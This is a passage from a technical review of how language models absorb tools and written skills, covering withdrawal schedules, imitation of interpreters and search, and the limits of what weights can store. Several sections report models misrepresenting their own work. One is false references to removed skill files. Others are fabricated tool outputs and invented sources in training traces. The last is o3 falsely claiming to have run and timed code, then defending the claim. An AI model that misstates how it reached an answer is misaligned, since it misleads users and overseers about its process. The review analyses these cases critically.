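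The small model almost never called the calculator of its own accord, so the students first fine-tuned it on calculator traces from a seven-billion-parameter model. They then gave it 100 steps of reinforcement learning in one of three ways: with no calculator, with a calculator throughout, or with a calculator that faded out. In the last version, the probability that the calculator worked in a given attempt at step t was about

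p(t) = max(0, 1 − t/67)

The calculator therefore worked in about half of the attempts at step 33 and in none from step 67 onward. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved in one try and in at least one of eight tries.

| Training | No calculator, one try | No calculator, eight tries | Calculator, one try | Calculator, eight tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never had the calculator | 36.8 | 60.2 | 48.4 | 61.5 |
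| Always had it | 3.6 | 21.2 | 54.3 | 72.1 |
| Had it withdrawn | 36.8 | 65.0 | 48.8 | 64.3 |

The model that always had the calculator in training performed very poorly without it. In about two thirds of its attempts, it still wrote calls to the missing calculator. When asked to make 17 from 49, 41 and 73, it wrote a call for 73 − 49 − 41, which is −17, then filled the rest of its output with more than 130 calls containing only the number 17 and never gave an answer. Much of the failure therefore comes from the model's habit of calling the tool, and is weak evidence of how well it can calculate.

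Withdrawal removed this habit. The model wrote no calls in 800 attempts without the calculator. Its first-try score was the same as that of the model that never had a calculator, so that score shows no sign of internalization. Its score over eight tries was 4.8 points higher, but with only 50 test problems, each score has a margin of error of about 12 points.

The students also note that the average reward kept rising after the calculator was removed, from 0.420 to 0.485. A model practising Countdown without a calculator would probably improve anyway, so the rise doesn't show that the earlier calculator helped. They add that the model kept most of the benefit of having a calculator at test time. But when tested with the calculator, it scored only 0.4 points higher on first tries than the model that never trained with one, while the model with constant access scored 5.9 points higher.

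The collapse also depended on how strong the initial calculator habit was. When the students started from a model that had learned the format but rarely used the calculator, constant access did no harm. That model scored 57.9% without the calculator, compared with 55.1% for its counterpart that never had one. Instilling the stronger habit itself lowered accuracy. A model that skipped this fine-tuning and trained without a calculator reached 55.3%, about 18 points more than the withdrawal model. The students ran each kind of training only once, so these comparisons are tentative.

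### Adding the missing result as a target

When the calculator stopped working in the Countdown study, nothing told the model what the calculator would have returned. Cui and colleagues supply that information in *Tool-to-Self*. They train the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with three vision tools: one reads text, one turns a chart into a table of numbers, and one finds an object and crops the image around it. The method has five parts:

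1. **Choosing questions.** The researchers keep tool-repairable questions (wrong alone, right with the tool's output). They drop those where the tool itself would fail on the reduced image that the model receives, unless a higher resolution solves the problem.
2. **Cold start.** A 235-billion-parameter model arranges these examples into tool traces, keeping the real tool outputs. The smaller model fine-tunes on its own part of each trace, plus a loss for predicting the tool's output, with a weight of 0.1.
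3. **Withdrawal.** Reinforcement learning lasts 600 steps. At first every tool call runs, and the probability that a call runs then falls in a straight line to zero at step 500. If a call doesn't run, the model writes the output itself and continues from there.
4. **Scoring the simulated output.** The real tool still runs, hidden from the model, and software measures how closely the simulated output matches the real one.
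5. **Self-distillation.** A copy of the model that sees the real output guides the model's predictions, as described earlier, with a weight of 0.05.

The reward for an attempt is

R = R(answer) + 0.5 · R(observation)

where R(observation) is the average match over the calls that did not run. Suppose the tool were a calculator, and the model had to write the product of 4,327 and 6,581 itself. The exact product and a correct answer would earn 1.5. A simulated product that scored 0.6 for its match, followed by a wrong answer, would earn 0.3. This means failed attempts can earn different rewards, and the model can learn from a question even when every attempt at it fails.

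R(observation) is zero if the model makes no calls, so the formula has the odd side effect of rewarding a correct answer more when the model first writes a call and simulates the result well. This may be why the model kept writing calls after the tools were removed. Turning the tools off and removing their instructions from the prompt lowered its average accuracy by less than 1.6% in relative terms, so continuing to write calls did little harm.

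Cui and colleagues compare the result with ordinary reinforcement learning without tools, starting from the same cold-start checkpoint. Neither model used tools at test time. The *Tool-to-Self* model averaged 74.3, compared with 70.8 for the other model, and scored higher on all 13 benchmarks. Its biggest lead was 11.9 points on V*, a test of small details in large images. About five of those points come from a decline in the comparison model, which scored 73.3 on V* after training, down from 78.5 for the original Qwen2.5-VL.

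Models that call tools at test time still did better on four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | *Tool-to-Self*, no tools | Best model with tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OCRBench (reading text) | 81.2 | 88.2 |
| V* (small details) | 85.2 | 88.2 |
| HR-Bench 4K (small details) | 75.5 | 77.9 |
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 90.0 | 90.3 |

These models differed in training as well as tools, so the differences in their scores are not tool gaps in the sense used here. They suggest, however, that vision tools still help most with reading text and finding fine detail. The *Tool-to-Self* model scores lower on these tests but runs 3.6 times as fast as it would with tools.

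The next table shows the results of removing or replacing parts of the method. Each internalization rate compares that version with the model trained without tools. "Match" is the average similarity between simulated and real outputs over the last 100 steps.

| Version | Average score | Internalization rate | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 74.3 | 42% | 0.783 |
| No output prediction in the cold start | 71.5 | 18% | 0.486 |
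| No reward for matching | 73.0 | 30% | 0.618 |
| No self-distillation | 73.6 | 35% | 0.721 |
| Neither matching reward nor self-distillation | 72.1 | 16% | 0.552 |
| Tools removed all at once at step 250 | 72.5 | 27% | 0.665 |
| A cost on each call instead of withdrawal | 71.9 | 13% | – |

Chance inflates all these rates, but every version is compared with the same model, so the differences between versions are more reliable than the rates.

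Gradual withdrawal alone seems to achieve little. Without the matching reward and self-distillation, the rate was 16%, close to the 14% from ordinary tool training in the researchers' earlier experiment. Removing the tools abruptly but keeping both signals gave 27%. The cold start matters because a model that begins with poor simulations has less to build on. Penalizing tool calls gave the worst result, probably because the model could avoid the penalty by not calling the tool, and then never practised producing its output.

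Some of the benefit doesn't require withdrawing the tool. Cui and colleagues trained a model by privileged distillation alone, on the same 30,000 examples and with an equal training budget. It averaged 73.0, a gain of 2.2 points over training without tools, compared with 3.5 points for the full method.

### Withdrawing written instructions

Researchers have tested withdrawal more often with skill files than with tools. A skill file is written advice, such as "take the object to the sink before putting it away", added to a model's prompt. It doesn't compute anything, and the same few sentences apply to every task of a given type, so it should be easier for a model to absorb than a calculator. Most of the tests use ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

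*SKILL0* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) withdraws skill files in three stages. On ALFWorld, the model may have up to six files, then three, then none. Every ten steps, the researchers compare its success with and without the skills on each type of task. They discard files that no longer help and keep the most helpful of the rest, up to the limit for that stage.

With a three-billion-parameter model and no skill files at test time, SKILL0 solved 87.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 78.2% for AgentOCR, a similar method without skills. On WebShop, SKILL0 scored 66.4% and AgentOCR 56.3%. SKILL0 also averaged 6.6 points higher than AgentOCR across seven question-answering tests, in which both models kept their search engine. Most of that difference came from one test, Bamboogle, where SKILL0 scored 63.7% and AgentOCR 24.0%. On the other six, SKILL0 averaged about one point higher.

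The benefit of the skill files rose early in training and later fell towards zero. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had absorbed the files' contents, but ordinary practice could also explain the fall, just as it could explain a shrinking tool gap.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) argue in *SKILLC* that SKILL0 measures how much a skill helps but uses that measurement only to decide when to remove the skill. The reward doesn't distinguish success that depends on the skill from success that doesn't. Their method has the model attempt the same task with and without the skill in the same training step, and gives more credit for unaided success.

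Suppose three of four aided attempts succeed, but only one of four unaided attempts does. Ordinary training compares all eight attempts with their common average of 0.5, so every success gets a credit of +0.5. Comparing each attempt with its own group's average instead gives the unaided success +0.75 and each aided success +0.25. SKILLC combines the two comparisons after rescaling them. It also shifts credit from aided to unaided attempts in proportion to the difference between the groups, so the shift disappears once the skill stops helping.

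Over five runs with a seven-billion-parameter model, SKILLC solved an average of 90.6% of ALFWorld tasks without skills, compared with 85.9% for SKILL0. On WebShop it solved 74.0%, compared with 70.9%. However, Lin and colleagues also report that GiGPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses no skills at any stage, scored 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop. A better training algorithm therefore helped about as much as the best withdrawal method, although the two might work better together.

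*Skill0.5* (Zhu, Yu et al., 2026) withdraws only part of the advice. The model absorbs general skills, such as how to recover from a mistake, but keeps task-specific skills, which are instructions for particular types of task, in its prompt. If it fails every attempt at a task, it tries again with the general skills added to the prompt, and training then teaches it to reproduce the successful attempts without them. On easy tasks, the method gives more credit when the task-specific skills made a difference. SKILLC uses the same kind of comparison for the opposite purpose, to reward independence from a skill.

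The researchers trained models on three of ALFWorld's task types and tested them on those and on the other three.

| Method | Skills in the prompt at test time | Familiar task types | New task types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | None | 80.5 | 43.4 |
| SKILL0 | None | 85.1 | 39.6 |
| SkillRL | General and task-specific | 90.8 | 45.3 |
| Skill0.5 | Task-specific | 93.1 | 58.5 |

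On WebShop, Skill0.5 beat SkillRL by 2.1 points on familiar product categories and 3.9 on new ones. SKILL0 did better than ordinary training on familiar tasks but not on new ones, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to habits that conflict with what new tasks require. The percentages are consistent with a test of 53 new tasks. If so, SKILL0 was only two tasks behind ordinary training, while Skill0.5 was seven ahead of SkillRL. The larger difference is more convincing, but Skill0.5 still had written help at test time, so its score doesn't measure what the model can do without it.

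### References to advice that is no longer there

A simpler approach is to remove the skill file all at once. The model solves tasks with the file in its prompt, and the developers then fine-tune it on its successful attempts with the file deleted. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He et al., 2026) found that this works well but leaves traces of the missing file in the model's reasoning. For instance, a model looking for a lamp might write "According to the skills" before explaining where it will search, although its prompt contains no skills.

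The researchers tested two models, with four and nine billion parameters, on ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of visual puzzles. After full fine-tuning, 12.2% to 46.0% of test attempts referred to the removed skill. The references came from the training text, where 18.3% to 75.4% of successful attempts contained at least one. Telling the model not to mention the skill raised the share of attempts with such references from 38.9% to 51.9% on 1,000 ALFWorld tasks, partly because some attempts now referred to the instruction itself.

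Masking the offending sentences worked much better. A small classifier finds them, and training leaves them out of the loss. With the four-billion-parameter model on WebShop, the rate fell from 46.0% to 3.4%, and success did not fall. The method masked at most 1.21% of the tokens in that model's training data in any of the three settings. Masking a similar number of random sentences left the WebShop rate at 49.4%.

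Further reinforcement learning without the skill is a poor substitute for correcting the text. After 60 updates, models trained on uncorrected text still had 69% to 86% of their original rate of references. The reward depends on completing the task, not on whether the source the model mentions exists. The calls to a missing calculator in the Countdown study were more damaging, because they stopped the model from answering. A false reference may not harm the answer, but it misleads anyone reading the reasoning about where the plan came from.

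Liu and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that a model can absorb the advice itself. After they fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter model on 773 successful ALFWorld attempts made without the skill, it solved 54.7% of test tasks. When they instead used the same number of successful attempts made with the skill, but removed the skill from the training data, it solved 82.5%. The difference is large, though some of it may come from the tasks, since a model without advice probably succeeds more often on easy ones.

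Their independent test of SKILL0 was less favourable. On ALFWorld, it reached 81.0% after 19.1 hours of training, with references to skills in 2.9% of attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the skill reached 92.0% in 5.7 hours, with no such references. The best result, 96.4% in 5.9 hours, came from fine-tuning on attempts with the references masked, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. In this comparison, using the skill to produce good training text worked better than withdrawing it gradually.

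### How much gradual withdrawal matters

Lu and colleagues tried several schedules on ALFWorld with the three-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of tasks the model solved with and without skill files at test time.

| Skill files during training | With skills | Without skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six, three, none; most helpful kept | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| Same limits, unhelpful files not discarded | 81.6 | 78.9 |
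| Same limits, files chosen at random | 76.6 | 62.9 |
| Six, four, two, one, none | 70.3 | 71.1 |
| Six throughout | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| None throughout | – | 78.9 |

Constant access led to dependence, as it did with the calculator. But three of the four withdrawal schedules did no better than training without skills, and two of those did clearly worse. Most surprisingly, the five-stage schedule scored 16.8 points below the three-stage one, although Lu and colleagues argue mathematically that removing fewer files at a time should make training more stable. The model trained on it also did badly with the skills in its prompt, so removing them was not the only problem. Chance may have a large effect on these runs, and some of the best schedule's nine-point lead over training without skills could be luck.

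The SKILLC results, averaged over five runs, suggest that the exact schedule matters less than practice without help. Fixing the share of aided attempts at one half instead of reducing it lowered success by only 0.8 points, while no longer pairing aided and unaided attempts within each training step lowered it by 3.3 points.

Every schedule that removes help completely makes the model earn rewards without it before training ends. This probably prevents dependence, but the Countdown result shows that it can do so without adding any skill. To outperform a model that never had help, the model seems to need a training signal that contains what the help contributed. *Tool-to-Self* uses the hidden tool outputs as that signal, and the fine-tuning experiments of Liu and colleagues use successful attempts made with the skill.

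Gradual withdrawal may still make such signals more effective, since *Tool-to-Self* reached a rate of 42% with it and 27% with a sudden cutoff. But the model with the sudden cutoff had full access for the first 250 steps, so it didn't have to simulate outputs in that period and received neither the matching reward nor self-distillation. A better test would withhold every tool call from the first step of reinforcement learning and use both signals throughout. If that run matched the full method, the cold start and the signals would be enough without the gradual schedule.

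## Models that imitate the tool in their own text

A model without its tool can still write the call and make up the result. *Tool-to-Self* deliberately trains a model to do this. The more accurately the model can predict what the tool would have returned, the more useful this is.

Imitating a tool helps a model when the tool's work breaks down into small steps that the model can write out. Suppose a Python program sets y to 1, then runs a loop with i equal to 0, 1 and 2, adding y × i to y each time. To answer directly, the model has to produce the final value, 6, at once. If it imitates the interpreter, it writes the value of y after each pass (1, 2, 6), and each value follows easily from the one before. Writing only the tool call doesn't make the result easier to predict, because after "CALCULATOR: 4327 × 6581" the model still has to produce the same eight-digit product without any intermediate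 steps.

When a model imitates a tool step by step in its own text, one wrong step can spoil everything after it. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps are right with probability pⁿ. With p = 97%, the model gets all 20 steps of a 20-step calculation right only 54% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires p to be about 99.5%.

### A model trained to predict what code does

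*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) introduces Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on records of running Python programs. The records cover more than 120 million functions and alternate between a line of code and the values of the local variables after it runs. The training objective includes predicting those values. Predicting the effect of one line is much easier to learn than predicting a program's whole output.

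The table shows accuracy on CruxEval, a test in which the model has to predict what a short function returns.

| How the model answers | Before reinforcement learning | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output immediately, ordinary prompt | 67.8 | 66.6 |
| Output immediately, in the format of the records | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| Variables line by line, then output | 87.3 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning in words, then output | 83.3 | 94.3 |

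The model scored lower with the interpreter's format alone than with an ordinary prompt, but writing out the intermediate values raised accuracy by nearly 30 points. After reinforcement learning, reasoning in words worked even better, but it used 1,164 tokens on average, compared with 497 for the line-by-line record.

The model's errors compound less than they would if they were independent. On CruxEval, 96.9% of the predicted sets of variables were exactly right. Judging by the average lengths, a record has roughly 20 steps, so independent errors would leave just over half of the records fully correct, but the final output was right 88% of the time. The errors probably cluster in a few difficult programs, and some affect variables that don't matter to the output.

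The team also trained several eight-billion-parameter models to measure what the execution records contributed. Each model saw seven trillion tokens, and the data differed only in the last trillion. Adding the records raised accuracy at predicting outputs from 44.6% to 73.9%. This is one of the largest gains from tool outputs in any matched comparison, although the model trained without the records may also have seen fewer short Python functions.

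The gain did not carry over to practical programming. On SWE-bench Verified, where models use tools to fix bugs in real software, the score was 18.6% without the records and 18.4% with them. Adding records of software agents at work raised the score to 22.1%. Knowing what each line of code does seems to be only a small part of repairing a large program, at least when the model can run the code.

In principle, a model could also do more than the tool it imitates. An interpreter cannot establish that a program will never stop, because it can only keep running it. The team tested whether models could tell if a program stops, using 230 programs, half of which never do. Code World Model got about 94% right when it could reason at length, but so did Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size. This result doesn't suggest that the execution records helped. When Code World Model had to answer immediately,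 it got 37% right, less than the 50% it would get by always answering that the program stops.

### Python that never runs

Some models imitate an interpreter although nobody set out to train them to. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, although it had no way to run code. Asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, followed by the word "output" and a made-up result, 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places. It then gave the correct answer, 3√13.

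The table compares four models. The last column gives the score when the researchers made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Answers with Python | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without | Usual score | Score when made to start with Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | 49.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | 36.2 | 60.4 |
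| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 18.6 |

(The paper also gives 35.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B without Python, but only 28.0% is consistent with its usual score.)

The two Qwen2.5-Math models do much better when they write Python, while Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT do worse. The models may write Python for different kinds of problem, so these figures don't prove that the code causes the difference. The last column is meant to test this, but the added sentence must do more than increase the use of Python. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 19.4 points, though it already wrote Python in 92.2% of its answers. Even if it had switched to Python in the rest and got them all wrong, its score would have fallen by less than five points.

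Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also unusually sensitive to its prompt. Shao and colleagues found that even irrelevant placeholder text could raise its score considerably. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and concluded that most understate how well the models perform before training. Part of the 15-point gain from starting with Python may therefore arise because the original prompt lowered the model's score.

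Reinforcement learning with rewards that did not depend on correct reasoning raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers containing Python to 90% or more. With random rewards, the share eventually reached 95.6% and accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the researchers rewarded correct answers. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping in the training objective, which can amplify whatever the model already tends to do.

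Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so whatever they improve must be a capability the model already had. Averaged over the different rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from words to Python. With rewards for correct answers, however, the use of Python first rose and then fell. After 150 steps, the model scored 78.2% while writing Python in only 47% of its answers, so its best results did not depend on imitating an interpreter more often.

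Researchers still dispute whether the Python itself caused the improvement. Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python. Rewarding answers for their format then no longer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score, but rewarding particular wrong answers still raised it as much as before.

The model may also have memorized part of the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random rewards leads the model to retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

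If so, the model might have recalled a correct "output" rather than calculated it. However, Shao and colleagues found that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. But it stopped writing code when they retold the same problems as stories, which suggests the habit depends on how a problem is worded.

Shao and colleagues conjecture that the model saw many worked solutions with code during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes training on reasoning combined with tool use for the Instruct models, but Shao and colleagues studied the base model, which doesn't get that further training. The base model's training text included material written by an earlier model, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, but that model was fine-tuned only on English reasoning without tools. So the documented tool data doesn't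 explain the habit. Ordinary web pages could, since many programming tutorials print results below the code, and pre-training teaches the model to predict every token, including those results.

### Replacing the search engine with a model

A language model can also stand in for a search engine. *ZeroSearch* fine-tunes a separate model to write documents in response to queries, some useful and some deliberately unhelpful. The model being trained practises on these documents, which gradually make the task harder. In *SSRL*, one model writes both the queries and the results.

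*Adaptive Tool Generation with Models as Tools and Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to tools in general. One model invents suitable tools for each question, a second reasons and calls them, and a third writes the tools' outputs from its own knowledge. The researchers keep about 60% of the resulting traces, mainly those that reach the right answer, and use 100,000 of them for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

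The table gives scores collected by Wang and colleagues for versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four tests whose questions require combining several facts.

| Method | Search in training | Search at test time | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | Bamboogle | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | Real | Real | 32.8 | 17.4 | 33.2 | 26.4 | 27.5 |
| *ZeroSearch* | Simulated | Real | 34.6 | 18.4 | 35.2 | 27.8 | 29.0 |
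| *SSRL* | Simulated | Simulated | 26.0 | 11.8 | 31.0 | 36.8 | 26.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | Simulated | Simulated | 33.6 | 10.0 | 34.5 | 40.0 | 29.5 |

The *ZeroSearch* result suggests that practice with simulated search transfers well to real search. Its model scored slightly higher than Search-R1 on all four tests. When both methods started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, their averages were equal. But both models could search during these tests, so the scores are not evidence that either model absorbed the tool's skill.

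The two methods that simulate search at test time look competitive on average only because of their Bamboogle scores. On the other three tests, *SSRL* averages 22.9 and Wang and colleagues' model 26.0, compared with 27.8 for Search-R1 and 29.4 for *ZeroSearch*. The gap is widest on MuSiQue, where both models score well below those with a real search engine. One likely reason is that their weights don't contain some of the facts the questions require.

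A simulated search result depends only on the query, the simulating model's weights and the random choices the model makes while writing. If a town elected a new mayor last week, none of these contains the mayor's name. The model can write a convincing article about the election, but it would name the right mayor only by luck. Imitating a calculator is different, because a model that has learned to multiply can work out products it has never seen.

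Simulated search can still help a model use facts it already has. In the earlier question about the fragrance Curious, for example, writing a made-up search result lets the model recall the singer's name before it has to recall her birthplace. The search format adds no new facts in such cases. If a separate, larger model writes the results, though, it may supply facts that the first model lacks.

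This makes one of Wang and colleagues' experiments hard to interpret. When they removed the simulated tools from the model they had trained from the base version, its average score fell from 29.4 to 19.5. If that model had been writing the tool outputs itself, the drop would show how much the format helps it recall what it knows, but if a stronger model had been writing them, part of the drop would come from losing the stronger model's knowledge.

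Another weakness of the training text is that it can contain invented sources. The model that plays the tools has instructions to write "authentic-looking" web addresses, timestamps and confidence levels, and to avoid obvious placeholders. The main filter checks the final answer, so a trace with invented sources can pass if the answer is right. According to the paper's formula, fine-tuning covers the whole trace, so the student also learns to write these details.

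### Invented tool use

In April 2025 the research organization Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code that it had no way to run. According to a summary on the developer site SegmentFault, o3 wrote in one conversation that it had timed code outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. It described the computer as a 2021 MacBook Pro with an M1 Pro chip and 32 GB of memory, running Python 3.11.1. In other conversations, it made up the time and details of a Python session. It sometimes defended its claims when users questioned them. Transluce found similar behaviour in o1 and o3-mini.

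These claims differ from Qwen2.5-Math's made-up outputs because they can be false even when the answer is right. If a model correctly works out that a number is prime but claims that it ran a program to check, the claim misleads the reader, much as the references to missing skill files do.

The training methods described earlier suggest two possible causes. Tool traces repeatedly show a call followed by a result, so a model trained on them may continue the pattern when it has no tool. And a reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't train the model to describe accurately how it reached that answer. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but the o3 examples don't directly support either.

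### Scoring predicted results against real ones

To find out whether a model can really do the tool's work, researchers can compare its made-up results with what the tool would have returned:

1. Give the model new tasks without the tool, and let it write both the calls and the results.
2. Run the real tool on those same calls without showing the model the output.
3. Score how often the made-up results match the real ones.
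4. Replace the made-up results with the real ones, let the model continue from there, and see how its final answers change.

The last step shows whether the model uses the results it writes. The table gives invented figures for three models that imitate a calculator. All three write perfectly formatted calls and results.

| Model | Results that match | Final answers right | Final answers right with real results |
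| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 93% | 91% | 97% |
| B | 4% | 5% | 96% |
| C | 4% | 70% | 71% |

Model A has learned to multiply, while Model B has learned only the format and bases its answers on the wrong numbers it writes. Model C also writes wrong results, but its answers mostly don't depend on them because it does the multiplication elsewhere in its reasoning. If we measured only final accuracy, C would seem to imitate a calculator fairly well.

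To attribute the skill to tool use, researchers also need a matched model trained without the tool. Zhou and colleagues ran a partial version of this test when they checked their student model's imitation of vision tools. The scores for Code World Model also separate form from content, with 99.6% of its records in a valid format and 96.9% of its predicted sets of variables correct.

The rule for scoring a model's imitated results has to suit the tool. A calculator result should match the real one exactly, while a depth estimate can be a few per cent off. Two search results can state the same fact in different words, so researchers should check the facts and whether the cited pages exist. When a model makes many predictions in a row, scoring each one twice helps, once after the model's own earlier results and once after the real ones. A large difference between the two scores would mean that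 early mistakes are causing later ones.

Some results can't be predicted. A program's running time depends on the machine, and a random number generator gives a different number each time. If a model makes up a random prime, a reader can still check whether it is prime, but a made-up running time was never measured, however plausible it looks.

The test would be easy to run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Researchers could execute the Python in its answers and compare the real outputs with the ones it wrote. If most of them matched, including on problems with changed numbers, the model would have learned some of what an interpreter does. Otherwise, any benefit from writing Python would have to come from how code lays out a problem.

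## What cannot be absorbed into the weights

Some of the help a tool gives can't be absorbed into the weights, however good the training is. A calculator only processes numbers already in the question, so its help is computation-bound, and a model could in principle do the same work. A search engine that returns yesterday's election result supplies information that isn't in the question, so its help is information-bound.

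The same tool can give either kind of help. Zooming in on a photograph is computation-bound if the model received the detail but failed to detect it, and information-bound if the detail was lost when software shrank the photograph to fit the model's input limit.

### Details the model never receives

Cui and colleagues devised a test to separate the two cases. A vision model doesn't receive the original image. Software shrinks the image to a pixel limit, and an encoder then turns it into numbers, one small square patch at a time. The test takes the tool-repairable questions (wrong alone, right with the tool's output) and goes through four steps:

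1. Shrink the image as the model's own software would.
2. Enlarge the result again, which does not bring back lost detail.
3. Run the tool on this degraded copy.
4. Show the model the tool's new output. If the model answers correctly, the question is computation-bound, and otherwise it is information-bound.

Suppose a tool reads "Platform 7" on a sign in a large photograph, and the model sees only a degraded copy. If the tool can still read the 7 in that copy, the model already had the evidence. If the digit has become a smudge that could be a 1 or a 7, no amount of training will let the model determine which it was.

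The internalization rates given earlier for ordinary reinforcement learning with tools, which peaked at 19% and ended at 14%, are for computation-bound questions. On information-bound questions, the rate stayed at about 2%. The shift between the two occurred where the decisive detail, after shrinking, was about the size of one patch.

Cui and colleagues then raised the resolution of the images in the information-bound questions. The model internalized these questions almost as well as the computation-bound ones, so the obstacle had been the missing pixels rather than the questions. Some of the improvement may be luck, because two models have more chances to give different answers about a detail when both can detect it.

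The test also depends on how well the tool handles blurred images. A text-recognition tool built for sharp images may fail on a blurred copy that a better one could read. Cui and colleagues suggest that lost detail limits their model on V*, where it scored three points below the best model with tools. But in the same comparison, the seven-billion-parameter *Zooming without Zooming* model, which also used no tool, came within 0.2 points of the best tool-using model. Unless that model received larger images, most of the detail needed for V* must survive the shrinking.

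### What the proofs about tools establish

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give two proofs that a tool such as a Python interpreter extends what a language model can do. One concerns a model's empirical support, which is the set of texts it writes with probability at least some threshold ε. They prove that, for some ε and some family of problems, a model's empirical support with a tool contains all the texts in its empirical support without one, plus others.

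The proof that the tool adds something uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that assigns a random string of m bits to every input and always returns the same string for the same input. A problem asks for the oracle's output on x. A model that can call the oracle gets the string. The same model without it has to guess, and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If y is a complete correct solution, then

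P(y without the tool) = P(y with the tool) · 2⁻ᵐ

If m = 20 and the model has a 50% chance of writing y with the tool, its chance without the tool is about one in two million. For any threshold between those two probabilities, such as 1%, the solution is inside the support with the tool and outside it without the tool.

The argument works because a random oracle follows no rule that a model could learn. Multiplication follows a short rule, and even SHA-256, a real hash function that Lin and Xu compare to a random oracle, is a published series of simple operations that a model could in principle write out. So the proof shows that some possible tools supply what no model can work out, but not that a calculator is one of them.

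The other theorem concerns length. A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model can carry it out within that budget, counting the prompt and the tool's output. For any budget, some problems are too large to work through in words but can still be solved with a program that fits. For example, a loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, while checking them in words at ten tokens each takes 100 million. The limit of 16,384 tokens in Lin and Xu's experiments would cover about 1,600 checks.

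The proof fixes the budget first and then picks a problem too big for it. This order matters because a large enough budget exists for any problem size fixed in advance.

The theorem is also about strategies rather than answers, so a model may be able to reach the same answer by a shorter method. Adding the numbers from 1 to ten million in a loop takes ten million additions, but a model can learn the formula n(n + 1)/2 in training and use it to write 50,000,005,000,000 in one line.

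A model could know a method perfectly and still lack the room to carry it out. The survey *Augmented Language Models* (2023) gives 213443³⁴⁴ as a calculation that arguably needs a tool. The result has 1,834 digits. Even with repeated squaring, the last step multiplies a 917-digit number by itself, which takes about 840,000 single-digit products with the school method.

Most benchmark problems are much smaller than this. Lin and Xu tested Qwen3-8B on 512 hard competition problems, with up to 256 attempts at each. The original model solved 68.4% of them in text alone, and a version trained with Python solved 82.0% when it could run code. The trained version newly solved 15.4% of the 512 problems and no longer solved 1.8%. These losses show a gap in the theorem about likely texts. A model with a tool could ignore the tool and write everything it wrote before, but a real model may not do so.

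The comparison also mixes the effect of Python with the effect of training, and it omits the trained model's score with Python switched off, which would show whether the model had absorbed the skill. The theorems don't predict that score. They compare a model with and without a tool while the weights stay the same, but absorption changes the weights. The length argument also applies only when problems have no size limit, and a benchmark has a largest problem.

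### How many facts fit in the weights

A search engine mainly supplies facts. Training can store a stable fact in the weights, but it can't store a detail lost from a photograph the model has never seen. The weights have limited room for facts, and a fact must appear in the training data often enough for the model to learn it.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge a model's weights can hold by training models from scratch on invented biographies. They chose each person's details at random, so a model could only memorize them. A detail with n equally likely values takes log₂ n bits to store. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter. After 100 exposures, they stored 1 bit per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

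A database of 100 million people, with the same details as in those biographies, would hold about 4.8 billion bits, or 47.6 bits per person. A birth date has 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, or about 16 bits. Birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun account for the rest. The city where a person works follows from the employer, so it adds nothing. The table applies the rates that Allen-Zhu and Li measured under different conditions.

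| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each fact 1,000 times | 2 | 2.4 billion |
| The same, with weights then compressed to 4 bits each | 0.7 | 6.8 billion |
| Each fact 100 times | 1 | 4.8 billion |
| Each fact 100 times, with seven junk tokens for every useful one | 0.05 | 95 billion |
| The same, with a special token marking the useful text | 0.5 | 9.5 billion |

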